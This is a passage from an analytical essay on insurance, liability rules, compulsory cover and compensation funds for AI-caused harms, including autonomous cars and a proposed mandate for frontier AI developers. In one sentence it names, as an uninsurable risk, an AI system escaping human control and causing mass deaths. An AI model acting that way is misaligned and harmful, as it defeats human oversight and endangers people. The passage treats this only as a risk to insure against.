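The expected loss is the same in both columns, but few firms would pay €59,500 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing €1 million. So correlation can make a risk uninsurable even when everyone knows its probability and size.

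During the COVID-19 pandemic, lockdowns closed many businesses at once, and most business interruption policies did not cover the losses or did not clearly do so. Faure and his colleagues report that American insurers closed 164,178 of 201,285 claims over COVID-19 orders without payment. Some politicians proposed forcing insurers to pay anyway. Faure and his colleagues object that insurers had collected no premiums for these losses, built up no reserves and required no precautions. An insurer could be in a similar position if a court interpreted an old policy as covering AI risks.

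He, Faure and Chen (2025), in *Insuring the ‘uninsurable’ cyberwarfare*, examine insurers' refusal to cover cyberattacks that count as war. They understand why insurers want to limit their exposure, but object that the exclusion removes cover when customers need it most. They propose sharing the risk in layers. Private insurers would pay for ordinary incidents, and the state would act as reinsurer of last resort for extreme ones, as it often does for terrorism and natural disasters.

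A state can help because it can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt from taxes, so it does not have to set the money aside beforehand. In the shared-model example, the state might cover everything above €100 million and charge insurers €9 million a year, the expected cost of its layer. The insurers would then need only about €99 million in capital, and the premium would fall from €59,500 to about €15,000.

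He, Faure and Liu prefer this arrangement to bailouts because it keeps private insurers involved and may preserve incentives to reduce losses. But those incentives depend on insurers charging careless customers more, and He, Faure and Chen found that cyber insurers do this less often than theory predicts. Cheap state reinsurance could then encourage risky behaviour that no one monitors.

### Applying the conditions to advanced AI

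Faure and Li did not apply their conditions to catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and none of Faure's AI papers with Li is mainly about such catastrophes. Leung and colleagues applied a similar list of conditions to one kind of disaster, the failure of a model that many firms use. The rest of the application below extends Faure's conditions and should not be read as his view.

An insurer may have thousands of customers in its pool, but if they all depend on the same three AI models, it has something closer to three independent risks. The pool is even smaller if the insurer covers the developers themselves, because only a few companies build the most advanced systems.

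Leung and colleagues think that insurers can partly assess the probability of a shared failure from providers' records of past incidents, although the data are sparse. They see no clear upper limit to the loss, because the number of firms that use each model is large and growing. For a catastrophe without precedent, such as an AI system escaping human control and causing mass deaths, insurers have no past claims from which to estimate the probability. If experts' estimates differ a hundredfold, the fair premiums based on them will also differ a hundredfold.

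The liability rule is also unsettled, especially for agents whose actions nobody predicted in detail. CSIS notes that AI vendors cap their liability by contract, which leaves more of the risk with the firms that use their models. An attack by AI agents could trigger a war exclusion if a state was behind it, and the insurer and its customer might argue for years about whether a state was responsible.

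Adverse selection looks more manageable. An insurer can ask which model a customer uses, require notice of any change and limit its total exposure to each provider. Developers are harder to judge because they know much more about their own unreleased systems than any insurer does.

Moral hazard seems to be a bigger problem for shared models than Leung and colleagues suggest. They consider it minor because the firms that use a model do not control its provider. But a firm can choose a more reliable provider or pay for a backup model, and full insurance weakens its reason to do either. They themselves recommend using more than one provider. Moral hazard is more serious for developers, who decide how much to test and when to release.

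Insurance for a shared model fails most clearly on independence and capacity. Leung and colleagues conclude that a premium high enough to cover the largest correlated loss would exceed what customers would pay, and they found no product that covers such losses across many insurers' customers. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on American nuclear liability law. This proposal resembles the layered approach that Faure and his coauthors recommend for cyberwar.

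A state could probably cover tens of billions of euros in losses from the failure of a shared model, but not the losses from a disaster that killed much of the population or destroyed the economy it taxes. A developer would know that neither it nor its insurer would pay most of the loss from such a disaster, so the threat of liability would give it far too little reason to prevent it.

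## When cover should be compulsory, and what should pay when it fails

A firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for has little reason to insure against losses beyond its assets, because it would go bankrupt and its victims would bear the rest. Faure and Li use this insolvency risk as their test for compulsory cover. They would require cover only where an activity could cause serious harm and the liable party might be unable to pay for it.

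### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose a firm with €1 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing €10 million of harm. For €30,000 a year it could take a precaution that halves the chance. Expected harm would fall from €100,000 to €50,000 a year, so the precaution would benefit society by more than it costs. But the firm can't lose more than its €1 million, so its own expected loss would fall only from €10,000 to €5,000, and it doesn't take the precaution.

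The firm will not buy full cover voluntarily either, because it would pay a €100,000 premium to avoid an expected loss of €10,000. Faure and Li cite earlier research that found such firms insure only up to the value of their own assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

| Expected yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| To society | €100,000 | €80,000 |
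| To the firm, uninsured | €10,000 | €35,000 |
| To the firm, full cover priced to its risk | €100,000 | €80,000 |
| To the firm, full cover at a flat €100,000 | €100,000 | €130,000 |

Compulsory full cover makes the firm face the whole €10 million through its premium. If the insurer adjusts the premium for the precaution, the firm can spend €30,000 on the precaution and save €50,000 in premium. The duty to insure also limits how much of the activity the firm undertakes. An uninsured firm carries on whenever the activity earns it more than €10,000 a year, even though the activity costs society at least €80,000.

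A firm that pays a flat premium loses money by being careful. Faure and Li rely on insurers to control this moral hazard, although they doubt that insurers can monitor digital risks cheaply. Where insurers cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, compulsory cover still pays victims and discourages activities that are not worth their risk, but it does not make anyone take more care.

Insolvency also affects the choice between liability rules, a point Faure and Li do not discuss. Suppose the same firm has €4 million in assets and courts can tell whether it took the precaution. Under fault-based liability a careful firm owes nothing, so the €30,000 precaution saves it €40,000 in expected damages and the firm takes it. Under strict liability the firm must also pay for accidents that happen despite its care, so the precaution saves it only €20,000 and the firm does not take it. The strict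 liability that Li and colleagues want for developers could therefore make a thinly capitalised developer less careful than a fault rule would, unless the law also ensures that the developer can pay.

### Why "high-risk" is the wrong test

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the resolution whose liability rules Li and colleagues criticised, would have required all operators of listed high-risk systems to hold liability insurance. Parliament adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament wanted insurance to be compulsory because these systems have significant potential to cause harm, and it cited compulsory motor insurance as a model.

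Faure and Li object that a system can be high-risk without threatening to bankrupt anyone. The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk because it can violate applicants' dignity. That may be a good reason to regulate the software, but an employer who wrongly rejects an applicant will usually be able to pay the damages. Compulsory insurance would then add costs without solving a problem. Conversely, few people would consider a serving robot especially dangerous, but if one badly burned several guests, the claims might exceed the restaurant's assets.

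The recruitment example works better for the employer than for the software company. Suppose a small vendor's program unlawfully screens out a million applicants across many employers, and the vendor owes each of them €500. The €500 million total would bankrupt it. Applying the insolvency test therefore means considering each liable party's possible losses and assets, with the type of technology only a starting point. Faure and Li ask for evidence on both losses and assets. They say the Expert Group came closer to this test than Parliament did, because the Group linked compulsory insurance to operators' likely inability to compensate victims.

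They also find Parliament's priorities odd. Industrial pollution has repeatedly bankrupted firms and left victims without adequate compensation, but the EU imposes no general duty to guarantee solvency for environmental harm. Parliament was ready to impose one for AI, even though hardly any information on AI losses existed.

Parliament's limits on damages would have weakened the duty further by letting operators pay less than the harm they cause, which compulsory insurance was supposed to prevent. It proposed capping an operator's payment at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for damaged property and immaterial harm, with each sum shared among all victims of a single operation of the system. If the €10 million of harm in the earlier example consists of injuries from one such accident, the firm and its insurer owe only €2 million. The precaution then lowers the expected payment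 by €10,000, so even a perfectly informed insurer could not offer a discount large enough to justify spending €30,000 on it.

Faure and Li argue that a duty to hold cover need not come with a cap on liability. For example, a law can require €5 million of cover and still make the firm pay for any liability above that from its own assets.

### What should count as cover

Faure and Li warn that if the law accepts only insurance, insurers would become de facto licensors of AI, and a useful technology might disappear because no insurer wanted to cover it. CSIS argues that something similar is already happening in the United States without a mandate. Many businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure, so insurers regulate AI by withdrawing cover. Under a mandate, operating without insurance would also be illegal.

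Faure and Li would therefore let firms use any sound financial security. They point out that no international liability convention accepts only insurance. The nuclear conventions allow "other financial security", and the European Commission's guidance on storing carbon dioxide underground lists funds, escrow accounts, bank guarantees and letters of credit. Parliament's text was a little more flexible than their criticism suggests, since it also accepted existing "voluntary corporate insurance funds" that covered the required amounts, but it did not provide for bank guarantees.

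Reserves are the simplest alternative. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but still paid enormous damages from its own resources. Other oil companies set up captives, which are insurance companies that they own. Faure and Li accept such self-insurance only if the firm has enough assets and somebody checks that it does. Checking is difficult because a regulator has to judge before an accident whether the firm could pay, and a software firm's value may collapse the day its product fails.

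Firms can also pool their risks without an insurer. Shipowners run mutual associations, known as Protection and Indemnity Clubs, that pay for members' liabilities to outsiders, including for oil pollution. Many hospitals share the cost of malpractice claims in a similar way. Each member pays for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to monitor the other members, and it understands their work better than an insurance company would. Faure and Li suggest that hospitals could use such a pool to cover a diagnostic robot's fatal mistake when the hospital, not the developer, is responsible. Mutual monitoring should work well for checking how doctors use the robot, but it will do little about a flaw in a system that every hospital in the pool has bought.

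Faure and Li think even a broad duty to insure should wait until enough cover is on the market. Otherwise, firms that cannot get cover would have to stop, and society would lose the benefits of the technology. European insurers made a similar complaint about Parliament's plan because they thought there was too little data, according to Law360's *EU Insurers Push Back On 'Premature' Mandatory AI Plans*. Parliament also saw the shortage of data, but expected that the Commission could work with insurers to create affordable policies.

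A legislator who waits for an insurance market to develop before making cover compulsory may wait a long time, because supply partly depends on demand. Firms that expect bankruptcy to limit their losses won't ask for full cover, so insurers have little reason to develop it. Requiring a small amount of cover at first, and raising it as more becomes available, would reduce this problem, though Faure and Li do not propose this.

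The law also has to decide who must hold the security. Parliament would have required frontend and backend operators to insure separately, and would have let victims claim the full amount from any of them. Faure and Li think this would add up costs needlessly. Using motor insurance as their model, they would impose the duty on one party that controls the activity, while leaving the others liable.

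### Cars without drivers

Every car on the road in the EU must have liability insurance. The insurance is tied to the vehicle, and an accident victim can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer cannot refuse to pay the victim on grounds such as the owner's breach of the policy. If the insurer thinks someone else contributed to the accident, it pays first and then tries to recover the money from that party (known as recourse).

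Faure and Li argue that the same system can handle autonomous vehicles, which they also discuss in a 2022 book chapter. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist because of a software error, she claims from the car's insurer and does not have to find out whether the developer, the owner or the road manager caused the crash. The insurer has the staff and the money to pursue the developer. They conclude that there is no problem from the victim's point of view, but concede that insurers might refuse to cover fully autonomous cars or charge prohibitive premiums.

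That conclusion may not hold in some countries, because motor insurance is liability insurance and normally pays only if somebody is liable. The cyclist is covered if the law makes a car's keeper strictly liable, but if liability depends on a driver's fault, the insurer may owe nothing when the car has no driver. Luik and Kinkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability*, see this gap in EU motor cover for the two highest levels of automation, at which the car needs no human attention while it drives itself. They would close it by adapting compulsory motor insurance to software failures and hacking. They oppose separate compulsory policies for cyber risks or producers' liability, because parallel systems would fragment the protection of victims. Their position is close to Faure and Li's preference for one policy attached to one activity.

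Britain has already closed the gap by statute. Morgan explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that accident law in England and Wales requires a negligent driver, and a car cannot be negligent. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 therefore lets victims claim directly from the vehicle's insurer without proving fault. Morgan calls the Act a "sticking-plaster solution" because it leaves the hard questions about software and causation to insurers. The Act also treats victims unequally, because a pedestrian hit by a human driver must prove fault while one hit by an autonomous car need not.

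Developers have a reason to make cars safer only if recourse works. A claim for €5,000 does not justify €50,000 of expert evidence about software, so an individual victim would never bring it. An insurer with a hundred similar claims has €500,000 at stake and might pay for that evidence. Morgan regards this ability to combine claims and litigate strategically as the real value of the British model. But manufacturers hold most of the evidence, because they control the vehicles' data and system logs, as the law firm Weightmans notes. In the EU, the disclosure rules of the revised Product Liability Directive should help insurers that take over victims' claims.

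If recourse fails anyway, the cost stays in motor premiums. Developers would then be affected only if customers avoided models that are expensive to insure. Some carmakers may solve the problem by accepting liability themselves. Weightmans describes a programme by the Chinese manufacturer BYD, so far available only in China, that moves towards making the manufacturer pay first.

Cars are also unusually easy to insure. Each has a registration number and a keeper, and the police can check its papers. The same could be true of a serving robot. A general-purpose language model runs in thousands of businesses at once, so it is hard to decide which of their activities a policy should cover. Faure and Li advise choosing one controlling party, but that would probably be the developer for some harms and the business using the model for others, which brings back part of the complexity they wanted to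 avoid.

### Compensation funds

Even with motor insurance, victims need another source of compensation when the driver flees or has no policy. In Britain that source is the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which the insurance industry runs and finances. Faure and Li think victims of AI may need a similar guarantee fund when an AI application has clearly caused the harm but nobody can identify which one. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian and drives off, as in the earlier example, such a fund could compensate her without making any of the five companies pay for an accident it cannot prove it didn't cause.

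Li and colleagues identify a second gap, created by their own limit on strict liability. If developers do not have to pay for dangers that science could not predict, people harmed by them get nothing from liability law, however well insured the developers are. Li and colleagues ask policymakers to develop separate compensation mechanisms for harm that occurs even when developers have done everything they should, but do not design one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds the same neglect across the literature on AI governance, which has focused far more on preventing harm than on compensating for it.

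Parliament opposed using a publicly financed EU fund to fill gaps in insurance, but it encouraged member states to set up special funds in exceptional cases and for a limited time. These would help when many people suffered harm far above the caps on damages, or when a system caused harm before the Commission had listed it as high-risk and so before anyone had to insure it. Neither case matches the gaps that Faure and his coauthors identify. A pedestrian injured by an unknown robot would have had no claim on such a fund unless her accident fit one of Parliament's exceptions.

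If taxpayers compensate the victims, neither the developer nor its customers pay for the residual risk, so they will use the technology too much. Faure prefers state reinsurance to bailouts partly because of the same concern about incentives.

A levy on the industry does better, but it can still weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose the five delivery companies are the same size and share the fund's costs equally. One of them could spend €50 per robot on better sensors and reduce the fund's expected payments by €80. Its own levy would fall by only €16, a fifth of the saving, so it would not buy the sensors. The fund could charge more to companies with bad accident records, and it could recover its payments whenever it later finds the culprit. But both measures require information about who caused the accidents, and the fund exists for cases where that information is missing.

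For unpredictable harm, the loss of incentives matters less, at least on Li and colleagues' premise that developers could not have prevented the harm. A levy on each deployment could even limit how much a system is used, much as strict liability does, by making it more expensive to use. But nobody can calculate that levy in advance for an undiscovered danger, so the fund would have to collect most of the money after the harm had occurred, when some of the developers responsible might no longer exist.

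### A mandate for frontier AI firms

Faure and Li wrote about restaurants, hospitals and cars. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the economics of compulsory insurance to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems and proposes a bolder mandate, which would cover only a few major developers and only catastrophic risks of the kind that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual that the developers own. Trout prefers this narrow mandate to a broad but shallow duty to insure routine AI risks.

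Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in AI insurance. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the research; the company did not.

Much of the proposal fits Faure and Li's criteria. It is specific to one technology and aims at losses that could exceed even a large company's assets. Faure and Li also suggest mutuals as an alternative to insurance, and a mutual suits an industry in which few outsiders can judge the risk. But this mutual would have far fewer members than a shipowners' club, and they would be fierce competitors. They may be unwilling to show each other unreleased systems, and they share an interest in safety rules that do not delay anyone's next product.

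The proposal conflicts most directly with the condition that cover must already be available. Trout doubts that a suitable insurer will emerge unless the law creates the demand, and would use the mandate to bring one into existence. Faure and Li fear that a mandate without a market stops useful technology. For restaurant robots their caution seems right, because the possible harm is limited and the benefits would be lost at once. It is weaker for a developer whose system could cause a catastrophe. If nobody will stand behind that risk at any price the developer can pay, a delay may be what the public needs. (This application is not Faure and Li's.)

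They also disagree about self-insurance. Faure and Li accept captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, as long as they have enough money to pay claims. Trout would bar pure captives, which insure only their owner, because the mandate is meant to provide outside supervision of the developer as well as to pay victims. Trout argues that developers take too little care not only because of insolvency but also because they race each other for market share, underinvest in safety research that would benefit their rivals, and tend to have overconfident founders. Requiring reserves doesn't address these other causes. A founder who wrongly believes that a disaster is impossible will set the money aside if the law requires it, and release the system anyway.

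Faure and Li accept psychological bias as an argument for compulsory insurance in one setting. People find rare disasters hard to imagine and so buy too little cover for their own homes, and France, among other countries, makes disaster insurance compulsory. Faure and Li do not extend the argument to firms that endanger others. Trout in effect extends it to those firms, and expects insurers to correct the most for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, since customers already have reason to avoid products that hurt them.

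It is uncertain whether an insurer would judge the danger better than the developer. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or rewarded customers for merely formal compliance. A single mutual insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but it would still have to price an event that has never happened. It would also have no financial reason to demand precautions that prevent only catastrophes larger than it could pay for. If it could pay at most €20 billion, it would lose no more from a €2 trillion catastrophe than from a €20 billion one.
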